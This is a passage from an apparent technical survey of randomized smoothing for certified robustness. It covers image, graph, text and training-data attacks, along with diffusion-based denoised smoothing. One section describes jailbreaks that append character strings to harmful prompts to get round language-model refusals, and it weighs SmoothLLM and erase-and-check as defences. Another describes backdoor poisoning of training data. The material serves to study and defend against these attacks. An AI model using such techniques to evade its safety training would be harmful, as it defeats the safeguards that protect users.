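If the classifier sees 45 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels and the adversary changes 8, Δ is 0.38, so the top class needs 88% of the vote. At 12 changed pixels, Δ exceeds ½ and even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. Showing fewer pixels reduces Δ but makes the image harder to recognize. With 100 visible pixels, accuracy on MNIST was 98.8% and the median certificate covered 4 changed pixels. With 5 visible pixels, accuracy fell to 32%. The best compromises were:

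| Dataset | Visible pixels | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

The medians count misclassified images as having no certificate. An attack on 275 MNIST images needed to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network, so the certificate probably understates the robustness by a lot.

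### Replacing values at random

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses noise that keeps each colour value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random. Suppose each value has 256 possible levels, the noise keeps 10% of the values, and the adversary changes one value. The original value then appears in 10% of the noisy copies of the clean image but 0.35% of the noisy copies of the altered one. The worst base classifier returns the top class whenever the original value appears, so the top class can lose 9.6 percentage points and needs 59.6% of the vote on the clean image to keep its majority.

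On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues used random replacement to certify 53.8% of images against one changed value and 17.6% against seven, compared with 37.2% and 13.8% for Gaussian noise. Hiding pixels works better still, with a median ImageNet certificate that covers all three colour values of 16 pixels, compared with one colour value of one pixel for random replacement.

The difference arises because the base classifier can distinguish genuine values from hidden ones, but not from random replacements. Levine and Feizi calculated the effect for an ImageNet-sized input made of random values. Hiding can keep 9.6% of the values and still require only 59.6% of the vote, and it gives the base classifier about 116,000 bits of information about the input. Random replacement gives it about 51,000 bits, although slightly more of the values are genuine.

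*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) later gave an almost tight certificate for smoothing by hiding pixels. The certificate can also guarantee that a class stays among the k classes predicted most often.

### Patches

A sticker on a stop sign changes many pixels, all next to each other. Hiding pixels at random makes no use of this. With 75 pixels visible in a CIFAR-10 image, the base classifier would see part of a 5 by 5 patch in 85% of the votes.

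In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) give the base classifier only one square block or one column of the image. A column s pixels wide can start at any of the w horizontal positions, wrapping around at the edge. An m by m patch overlaps m + s − 1 of these columns, wherever it is. The network can classify all w columns, so the vote count is exact and the certificate has no failure probability. The patch cannot change the prediction if the top class leads the runner-up by more than 2(m + s − 1) votes, since each affected column can take a vote from one class and give it to the other.

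With columns 4 pixels wide, for example, a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image overlaps 8 of the 32 columns. If 25 columns vote "frog" and 7 vote "deer", the patch can reduce the lead of 18 by at most 16, so "frog" still wins. In practice the network may also abstain on a column or vote for several classes.

Column smoothing certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 by 5 pixel patches and classified 83.8% correctly when there was no patch. The best earlier certified defence, which analysed the network layer by layer, certified 30.3% and classified 47.8% correctly without a patch. On ImageNet, column smoothing certified 13.9% of images against patches covering 2% of the image.

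Better base classifiers raised the ImageNet figure without changing the proof. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) used vision transformers, which cut an image into small tiles and can skip the hidden ones. Their larger model certified 38.3% of images against patches of the same relative size, with an accuracy of 69.3%. Skipping tiles also cut the time needed to classify 1,024 images from 150 seconds with a smoothed ResNet-50 to 14 seconds with a transformer of similar size.

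Masking defences have since overtaken smoothing on clean images. PatchCleanser, by Chong Xiang and colleagues, covers a small part of the image at a time, using enough masks that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. It certifies an image if the network returns the correct label under every pair of masks. If an adversary then adds a patch, the mask that hides it gives the correct label, and adding a second mask never changes that label. A mask that misses the patch might give a wrong label, but adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct one, which reveals the error. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 62.1% against a 2% patch and an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%.

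These figures depend on a network that can classify masked images correctly. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images with two normally trained networks. Training the networks on masked images raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%, and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. The defence ran the network 666 times per image.

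Smoothing keeps one advantage that matters after deployment, when a camera might receive an image that already contains a patch. If the column vote on that image has a large enough lead, every image that differs from it by one patch has the same label, including the unseen clean image. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that PatchCleanser's certificate can't do this when the patch has fooled the network. The network mislabels the patched image, but the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, so the labels can't all agree. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by using up to four masks and applying different tests to clean and patched inputs. Their method certified 35.1% of ImageNet images after an adversary had added a 16-pixel patch, while the best earlier masking method certified none.

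### Edges in a graph

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's attributes and links. An adversary can add or delete links. One can write a graph as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each pair of linked nodes, and flip entries at random. But real graphs have few links. Cora-ML, a citation network with nearly 3,000 papers, has about six links per paper, and flipping 1% of its entries would add about 28 random links to each paper.

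*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) therefore uses two flip probabilities, a small one (p₊) for adding links and a large one (p₋) for deleting them. The noise depends on the input, but this doesn't break the proof as a varying σ would, because the noise on each entry depends only on that entry. Entries the adversary doesn't change have the same noise distribution before and after the attack, so they cancel out of the comparison.

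To see how the certificate works in the simplest case, suppose the noise deletes each link with probability 0.8 and never adds any, and the top class has 99% of the vote.

- If the adversary adds r links, the noise deletes all of them with probability 0.8^r. In that case, the noisy graph has the same distribution as before the attack. The top class therefore keeps at least 0.99 × 0.8^r of the vote, which is above ½ for up to 3 added links.
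- If the adversary deletes r links, the noise would have deleted the same r links anyway with probability 0.8^r. At worst, all of the original 1% of wrong votes came from those cases. The wrong classes' share is then at most 0.01/0.8^r, which is below ½ for up to 17 deleted links.

When the noise both adds and deletes links, the proof groups the noisy graphs by how many of the attacked entries the noise flipped. If the adversary adds r_a links and deletes r_d, this number runs from 0 to r_a + r_d. All graphs in a group have the same likelihood ratio, so the Neyman–Pearson argument needs only r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however large the graph is. Lee and colleagues had needed up to (d + 1)² groups for an input with d entries. The new grouping cut the time to compute their ImageNet certificate from four days to 2.5 milliseconds, with the same certified accuracy.

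The two flip probabilities made the largest difference on Cora-ML's node attributes, which are also mostly zeros. The average certificates were:

| Noise | Deleted attributes | Added attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One flip probability, 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hiding 80% of the entries | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.7 | 2.1 |

Changes to links were harder to certify against than changes to attributes, and added links were the hardest. Most nodes have few genuine links, so a handful of fake ones can outweigh them. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the graph networks they tested was really robust.

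Certifying many added links requires noise that also adds many, which can destroy the graph. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cleans up each noisy graph before classifying it, using the nodes' attributes to guess which links are real. This step doesn't affect the proof, because it is part of the base classifier. The method also discards votes in which the network has low confidence. The proof still holds, because discarding a vote is equivalent to giving it to an extra class that can never win. On Citeseer, another citation network, these changes raised certified accuracy against up to 20 added links from 14.7% to 72.6%. However, the original smoothed classifier's accuracy was only 14.7% even without an attack, about what guessing among Citeseer's six classes would give.

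### Words and edit distance

The same arguments work for text, with words in place of pixels. In 2020, Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu certified classifiers against synonym swaps by replacing every word with a random one from a list of similar words. If the lists for "good" and "great" overlap by 90%, swapping one word for the other can shift the vote by at most 10 percentage points. Three such swaps can shift it by at most 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 points. The certificate covers only swaps within the lists, so it doesn't protect against synonyms missing from them.

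Masking random words removes this restriction, since a hidden word can't affect the prediction, whatever it is. The formula for Δ is the same as for hidden pixels. In a 40-word text with 4 visible words, changing two words can shift the vote by at most 19 points. Jiehang Zeng and colleagues reported in 2021 that they could certify more than half of the news texts in the AG News dataset against any change to five words.

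Both methods assume the adversary replaces words but doesn't add or remove any. An inserted word shifts all the later ones, so a position-by-position comparison would count them all as changed. Edit distance avoids this by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another.

In 2023, Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues certified sequence classifiers under edit distance by randomly deleting elements of the input. Suppose the noise deletes each element with probability q and the adversary substitutes r elements. With probability q^r, the noise deletes all the substituted elements, and what remains is the same as without the attack. The top class's share, p_A, can therefore fall by at most 1 − q^r, so the prediction is safe if p_A − (1 − q^r) > ½. The same condition covers any mixture of r edits.

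They applied this to malware detection, where the sequence is a program file and its elements are bytes. A file is long enough that a classifier can still work after losing nearly all of its bytes, but a sentence is much too short for noise this strong. If q is 0.995, for example, 128 edits can shift the vote by 47 points, so the top class needs 97.4% of it. Their smoothed detector had a certified accuracy of 91% against 128 edited bytes.

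### Prompts to language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but adversaries can often get round this with a jailbreak, an attack that rewords the request or adds text to it. In *SmoothLLM* (2023), Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed a defence. Their method makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and collects the model's responses. A separate judge labels each response as harmful or not, and SmoothLLM returns a response with the majority label.

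The guarantee covers attacks that add a string of characters to the end of a request. It assumes the string is "k-unstable", meaning it stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the added string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random in each copy. At least 8 of those changes fall within the string about 86% of the time. If the string is 8-unstable, each copy has at least a 0.86 chance of being safe, and a majority vote over ten copies blocks the attack about 99.9% of the time.

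This is a much weaker kind of guarantee than the Gaussian certificate because it requires an assumption about the attack, which the adversary chooses, and nobody can check that assumption for a string they haven't seen.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that an attack always fails once enough of its characters are changed. They used known attacks against two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. In one case it followed the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of changed characters, which levels off at about 1.3%. They proposed a weaker assumption, that an attack may still succeed with probability ε after k or more changes. By the same curve, ε is below 5% at k = 6, and they concluded that using ten randomly changed copies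 of the prompt would block at least 95% of such attacks.

The new assumption is more realistic, but ε still comes from known attacks, and the analysis assumes that attackers don't adapt to the random changes. The curve also averages over many attacks, while the vote only helps against an attack that usually fails after a random change. If 5% of the attack strings survived every random change, voting over more copies would never stop them. The result is therefore best read as an estimate of how well SmoothLLM works against attacks like the ones tested.

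Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives a stronger guarantee against a narrower range of attacks. It uses a safety filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To protect against up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) added at the end, it runs the filter on the whole prompt and again after erasing the last token, the last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added such an ending to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the method rejects the prompt whenever the filter labels that request as harmful. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method provably caught 92% of harmful prompts and accepted 94% of safe ones.

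This proof doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is, so the 2025 findings about SmoothLLM don't weaken it. But it doesn't cover an adversary who rewords the request, and the number of filter runs grows quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. Erasing every possible set of 20 tokens from a 120-token prompt would take more than 10²² runs. Neither defence's guarantee covers attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe as a distinct threat.

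### Rotations and other image transformations

A small rotation can move an image a large ℓ2 distance, but the adversary chooses only one number, the angle. If noise on the angle could replace noise on the pixels, the Gaussian certificate would apply in one dimension. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 99% of the vote, the certified radius would be 10 × 2.33, or about 23 degrees.

The proof works only if two successive transformations add up to a single one. Brightness changes meet this condition as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range, because raising brightness by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as raising it by 0.3. Rotations don't meet it, because a rotated pixel usually lands between the points of the grid and software has to interpolate, or compute new values from the neighbouring pixels. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 therefore gives a slightly different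 result from rotating it by 15, and a certificate that ignores the difference can be false.

Marc Fischer, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev dealt with interpolation error in 2020 by smoothing twice. They added noise to the angle, and made the base classifier itself a smoothed classifier with Gaussian noise on the pixels. This base classifier's ℓ2 radius has to be larger than the interpolation error.

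In TSS (transformation-specific smoothing), Linyi Li and colleagues add noise to the parameter for transformations that combine exactly, but not for rotation and scaling. For rotation, they turn the image by many closely spaced angles and compute a bound M on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of these samples. They compute M by bounding how fast interpolated pixel values can change with the angle. Then they certify each sample with ordinary Gaussian noise. If all samples have the same label and a certified radius above M, no rotation in the range can change the prediction.

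TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet images against every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. It was the first method to get useful certificates for such transformations on ImageNet. It requires many Gaussian certificates for each image, and the guarantee covers only rotations computed with the interpolation method that the proof assumes.

### Corrupted training data

An adversary might also change some of the training examples before the classifier is trained. To certify a prediction against this, one can treat the whole training set as part of the input. The base classifier then includes the training procedure, and each vote comes from a model trained on a different noisy version of the data. A certificate guarantees that the vote on a given test input would have had the same result if the adversary had left the training data alone.

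Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues applied this to wrong labels in 2020. With two classes, they flip each training label with probability q, train a model and take its prediction. Using the KL divergence, one can show that the vote withstands r labels flipped by an adversary if

r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) < −½ ln(4p_A(1 − p_A)).

With q = 0.3 and p_A = 0.99, this allows 4 flipped labels.

Training thousands of models would take too much computation, but they avoided this for models that fit a linear function to fixed features by least squares. The prediction of such a model is a weighted sum of the training labels. Flipping labels at random makes this a sum of independent random terms, and a standard inequality bounds the probability that the sum is on the wrong side of the threshold. This gives a lower bound on p_A without any sampling, and the bound can be much closer to 1 than one estimated from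 any practical number of votes. If the bound is 1 − 10⁻²⁰, the certificate covers 65 flipped labels.

In a backdoor attack, the adversary adds a small pattern to some training images so that the trained model gives a chosen answer when the same pattern is added to a test image. RAB, by Maurice Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every training image and to the test image. The usual radius then applies to the total change across all these images. If the adversary changes m training images and the test image by ε each, the total ℓ2 change is ε√(m + 1). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius of 1.16 covers 134 poisoned training images if ε is 0.1, but none if ε is 1.

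Rose and Oprea reduce this problem by combining noise with bagging, in which each model trains on a small random sample of the data. Suppose the adversary changes 1% of the training examples by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5 each, and every model trains on 100 examples drawn at random. Each sample then contains one poisoned example on average, and 63% of the samples contain at least one. With bagging alone, we have to assume that a single poisoned example can change a model's vote, so vote shares could shift by 63 percentage points and no certificate is possible.

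Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 partly hides the poisoned examples that remain. If a model has drawn s of them, the noise limits the shift in its vote to 2Φ(√s/2) − 1, which is 38 points for one poisoned example and 52 for two. Averaging over the possible values of s gives an overall limit of 29 points, so the prediction is safe if the top class has more than 79% of the vote. This example uses total variation distance, the simplest of the f-divergences (a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are). Rose and Oprea can combine several f-divergences to get a tighter bound.

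Their framework sets separate limits for the number of poisoned examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label and the change to the test input, so it can combine threats that earlier certificates handled one at a time. The clearest gain was against backdoors on a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, with ℓ2 changes of up to 1. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once the adversary poisoned more than 0.5% of the training set, while the new method still certified over 45% of test images at 2%.

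The added noise helps only in a fairly narrow range. On MNIST, the certificates for changes of up to 2 were hardly better than those from bagging alone, which allows changes of any size. Random label flips improved on bagging only in the tasks with two classes, because each example has just one label and a wrong one does a lot of damage. The method also requires training many models, 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, though the same models can classify every test image.

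As with patches, a fixed scheme can replace the random one. In 2021, Levine and Feizi split the training set into separate parts, trained one model on each, and had the models vote. Adding or removing an example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If the top class leads by 101 votes, the prediction provably stays the same after 50 examples are added or removed. This guarantee requires no sampling and has no failure probability.

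## 2020 to 2026: certifying existing classifiers with denoisers and diffusion models

Gaussian smoothing needs a base classifier that can recognize very noisy images, and until 2020 this usually meant training a new network for each noise level. Retraining a good existing classifier takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible for someone who can only use the classifier through an online service. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of it.

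### The denoiser and classifier as a pair

Let h be the existing classifier and D the denoiser. Smoothing uses f(z) = h(D(z)) as the base classifier. The Gaussian certificate holds for any base classifier, so it holds for f however poor the denoiser is. The certificate covers only the vote over f's predictions under noise, and h on its own is as easy to fool as before.

Earlier defences tried to remove the adversarial change itself, and attackers broke many of them. D only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, a standard problem in image processing.

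Salman and colleagues trained D with two losses. The usual one is the squared error, E‖D(x + δ) − x‖², which rewards a faithful picture. Their stability loss rewards a picture that the classifier labels correctly:

E[−log H_c(D(x + δ))],

where H_c is the classifier's score for class c, and c is the label it gives the clean image. The weights of h stay fixed, and training needs no human labels. If the defender can't compute gradients through h, other classifiers can take its place during training. Denoisers trained with the stability loss left strange artefacts in the images but certified more of them.

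On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 with no denoiser had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or 31% when the denoiser was trained with substitute classifiers. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52%. The gap was wider at radius 1.0, with 14% for the standard classifier with a denoiser and 39% for the one trained on noisy images. Salman and colleagues also certified the online image classifiers of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to the models' internals. They could afford only 100 noisy copies per image, which limits the certified radius to about 0.37 at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

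### Why diffusion models suited the job

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. In training, one picks a clean image x and a timestep t, and mixes the image with standard Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last, where hardly any of the image remains. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε, so it is a Gaussian denoiser for every noise level. Companies had already trained very large networks of this kind to generate images.

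Kyungmin Lee tried this combination in 2021 and certified 41% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, suspected that the diffusion models of the time had not been good enough. Their own method takes a publicly available diffusion model and a publicly available classifier and trains neither. For each noisy copy, it works as follows:

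1. Find the timestep t at which σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t.
2. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √ᾱ_t. This gives √ᾱ_t · x plus noise of size √(1 − ᾱ_t), exactly the mixture used to train the diffusion model.
3. Run the diffusion model once to get its estimate ε̂ of the noise, and compute the clean image x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂)/√ᾱ_t.
4. Classify x̂.

The votes then go into the usual CERTIFY procedure. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so σ = 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes σ = 1 in step 1. The matching timestep has ᾱ_t = 0.5, so step 2 multiplies the noisy image by √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

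For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters and an ordinary accuracy of 88.6%. They certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, up from a previous best of 57%, and 54.3% at radius 1.0. They also reported a lead over all earlier methods up to radius 2.0, but in their table DRT, an ensemble method, is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0.

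Training a denoiser on many noise levels improved accuracy even when it was used at only one. Carlini and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 diffusion models and measured a fixed classifier's accuracy on the denoised images at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at σ = 0.5, 68.1% with one trained at three noise levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. The denoisers from 2020 had each been trained at a single noise level.

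### One denoising step or many

Image generators normally run the diffusion model hundreds of times per image. Each step estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards it and adds a little new noise. Using many steps produces sharper images than using one, but classifiers labeled the one-step images correctly more often.

Training minimizes the network's squared error, so its one-step estimate is roughly the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. That average is blurry but mostly faithful. The many-step process produces just one of the possible images, which is sharp but may have the wrong details. Carlini and colleagues argue that the first estimate is already computed from all the information in the noisy copy, and that the fresh noise added in later steps can only destroy some of it. With many steps, the denoiser also does part of the classification,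 because it has to select which details to fill in.

But the same paper shows that more steps can improve accuracy if the sampler adds no fresh noise. With an 18-step sampler of this kind, a Wide-ResNet (an ordinary convolutional network) recognized 53.8% of denoised CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0, compared with 35.8% after one step. A vision transformer improved only from 50.8% to 54.0%. This sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, so a certificate that needs 100,000 copies takes 3.5 million runs.

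### DensePure's second vote

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) denoises each noisy copy 40 times with different random draws, taking ten steps each time, and classifies all 40 results. The majority label becomes that copy's single vote in the smoothing procedure. The certificate still applies because the base classifier is allowed to be random.

They prove that an ideal diffusion model, given a noisy copy z, produces a clean image x′ with probability density proportional to

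p(x′) · exp(−‖x′ − z‖²/(2σ²)),

where p is the density of natural images. The likely results are therefore images that are both common and close to z. Voting over many of them picks the class with the largest total probability, which is the best possible guess from z if the classifier labels clean images correctly.

To see why this enlarges the radius, suppose that for every noisy copy, 60% of the possible clean images show dogs and the rest show cats. A single random draw shows a dog 60% of the time, which gives a radius of 0.25σ. A majority vote over 40 draws returns "dog" about 87% of the time, which gives a radius of 1.13σ. Consistent with this explanation, taking more denoising steps lowered certified accuracy in experiments without the second vote but raised it when the vote was added.

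On the same 500 ImageNet images, with the same diffusion model and classifier, the second vote raised certified accuracy from 74.0% to 77.8% at radius 0.5 and from 31.0% to 42.2% at radius 2.0. It requires running the diffusion model 400 times per noisy copy, or 4 million times per ImageNet image with 10,000 copies. Xiao and colleagues list this as their main limitation. It probably makes the method impractical outside research.

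*DiffSmooth* (2023) also adds a second stage of smoothing, applied locally around the denoised image. It uses classifiers already trained to withstand noise rather than ordinary classifiers.

### Several noise levels

Since one diffusion model can remove noise at every σ, a defender can build several smoothed classifiers without further training. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, try them in order from the largest σ to the smallest, stop when a class gets more than half of the vote, and return that class.

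The certificate has to cover the classifiers that abstained as well as the one that answered. Suppose the classifier with σ = 1 gives "cat" 45% of the vote and abstains, and the one with σ = 0.5 answers "dog" with 90%. The second classifier alone would certify a radius of 0.64. But a change of length 0.13 might lift "cat" above half of the first classifier's vote, and the system would then return "cat", so the certified radius is 0.13. If "cat" had received 20% instead, the certified radius would be 0.64.

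A classifier in this chain should thus spread its votes across many classes whenever it can't recognize the image. Diffusion models often prevent this because they tend to fill in one particular class, such as the one that usually goes with a certain background. Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model to give consistent results when the original image is recoverable and varied ones when it isn't. In one experiment, the two changes together raised accuracy without an adversary from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%. Sun and colleagues later replaced the fixed order with a separately certified choice of σ.

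In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) start denoising from pure noise and use the input to guide each step. They treat every step as a differentially private mechanism and add up the privacy losses to get one certificate for the whole sequence. This extends the two-step method by Saiyue Lyu and colleagues. They report gains in both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

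### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for a separate classifier. Some diffusion models take a class label as an extra input. These models should reconstruct an image better when given the correct label, so one can try every label and choose the one with the smallest error. More precisely, the weighted sum of squared errors over all timesteps gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under each label, and Bayes' theorem converts these bounds into class probabilities.

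This classifier can be certified without further smoothing, because the errors are already averages over Gaussian noise and so have a bounded Lipschitz constant. But the certified radius can't exceed 0.39, and it averaged 0.156 in their tests. They got much stronger certificates by applying ordinary smoothing on top, which requires the classifier to handle noisy images. In their best version, the model first denoises the noisy copy once. It then adds more noise to the noisy copy at each of many levels and denoises the results under each label. It picks the label whose reconstructions are closest to the first denoised image.

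On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues certified 82.2% of images at radius 0.25 and 70.7% at radius 0.5, with 91.2% accuracy without an adversary. They used no extra training data and only 10,000 noisy copies per image. However, they ran the diffusion model on each copy for ten labels and 1,000 levels of added noise, which comes to about 100 million runs per image, compared with 40 million for DensePure on CIFAR-10.

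The amount of computation also grows with the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a quick first pass discards unlikely labels. The ImageNet tests used only images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The method certified 38.3% of them at radius 0.5, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison.

### The mismatch between denoised and clean images

The classifier in the pair was trained on clean photographs, but it receives denoised ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, work out the difference by substituting x_t into the formula for the denoised image:

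x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier thus receives the clean image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. This change in the distribution of inputs, called a covariate shift, grew steadily with σ in a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Carlini and colleagues had already found a simple remedy, fine-tuning the classifier on denoised training images. Hedayatnia and colleagues draw noise at random, take a gradient step that changes it to increase the classifier's error after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting denoised images. This resembles SmoothAdv, except that the attack changes the noise instead of the image.

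With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 30.6% without fine-tuning, 48.8% after fine-tuning with random noise and 54.6% after fine-tuning with worst-case noise. At radius 1.0 the figures were 23.0%, 42.8% and 46.6%. The 46.6% is the highest in the table below, but some of the advantage may come from the training set-up, because fine-tuning with random noise also did much better than the 36.4% that Carlini and colleagues had reported at this radius with the same diffusion model and a stronger classifier.

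### Certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at each ℓ2 radius, using the best noise level for that radius. "Extra data" means images beyond the dataset's own training set, usually from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of labelled photographs. The table includes the 2021 ensembles of Horváth and colleagues, which use no denoiser, for comparison.

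| Method | Year | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | | | |
| Ensembles | 2021 | no | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 | – | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 2022 | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 | – | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned transformer | 2022 | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 | – | – | – |
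| Xiao and colleagues | 2022 | yes | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 | – | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 2024 | no | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 | – | – | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2025 | no | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 | – | – | – |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | | | | |
| Ensembles | 2021 | no | – | 57.0 | – | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | yes | – | 71.1 | – | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
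| Xiao and colleagues | 2022 | yes | – | 77.8 | – | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2025 | not stated | – | 74 | – | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Small differences between rows of the table mean little. The 2025 ImageNet figures come from 100 images, so their margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Several others come from about 500 images, with a margin of about 4 points. The same method can also score differently when another group runs it. When Xiao and colleagues reran the one-step method on ImageNet, they got 47.0% at radius 1.5, compared with 38.1% in the original paper. DensePure beats their rerun by 7.6 points at that radius, about half the gap in the table.

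### Denoiser, classifier or data?

A better denoiser helped on ImageNet. The 2020 denoiser with a ResNet-50 certified 20% of images at radius 0.75, while one-step diffusion with a Wide-ResNet trained on ImageNet alone certified 48% in tests by Xiao and colleagues. That is about as good as the 2021 ensembles, which certified 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 44.6% at radius 1.0. One-step denoising's lead in 2022 therefore seems to come largely from BEiT and its extra training data. Chen and colleagues found the same on small ImageNet images, where one-step denoising with a small classifier and no extra data certified 30.7% at radius 0.5, slightly less than the 31.5% of a network trained with Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty.

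DensePure depends less on the classifier. It raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 48% to 61%, so its second vote can apparently provide some of the benefit of a larger classifier.

The CIFAR-10 results separate the causes better. With a ResNet-110 at radius 0.5, the 2020 denoiser certified 41% and the diffusion model 45.2%, a small improvement for a much stronger denoiser. The older denoiser had been trained through the classifier, so the mismatch affected it less. Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% with a Wide-ResNet and 63.0% with a transformer that had extra data. After fine-tuning on denoised images, the Wide-ResNet reached 63.8% and the transformer 65.5%. Most of the transformer's advantage therefore came from tolerating slightly odd images, which the smaller network could learn to do from CIFAR-10 alone.

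### What happens at large radii

At large radii, the one-step method certifies fewer images than DRT, which trains directly on noise. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, the one-step method certified 13.1% and DRT certified 23.4%. Such radii require σ = 1, which means the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value equals the full range from black to white. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the denoiser, which tends to invent content at this noise level and so gives the classifier a plausible picture of something else.

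This doesn't make any certificate false, because a certificate only guarantees that the label stays constant, not that it is correct. But it does lower accuracy, or split the vote and shrink the radius.

Some of this loss is unavoidable because no denoiser can restore what the noise has erased, but later methods recovered part of it. DensePure raised certified accuracy at radius 3.0 from 19.0% to 25.8%, and Hedayatnia and colleagues raised it from 13% to 29% by fine-tuning the classifier, though they tested on only 100 images. Fine-tuning is more practical because certification still takes one diffusion run per noisy copy.

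## 2020 to 2026: regression, segmentation, detection and reinforcement learning

The Gaussian certificate guarantees that a single label stays the same. Many systems return something else, such as a steering angle, boxes around the cars in a photograph, a label for every pixel or a series of moves in a game. These outputs rarely stay the same under attack, so a useful guarantee has to limit how much they change. They also differ slightly between noisy copies of the input, so a majority vote does not work.

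### Medians instead of averages

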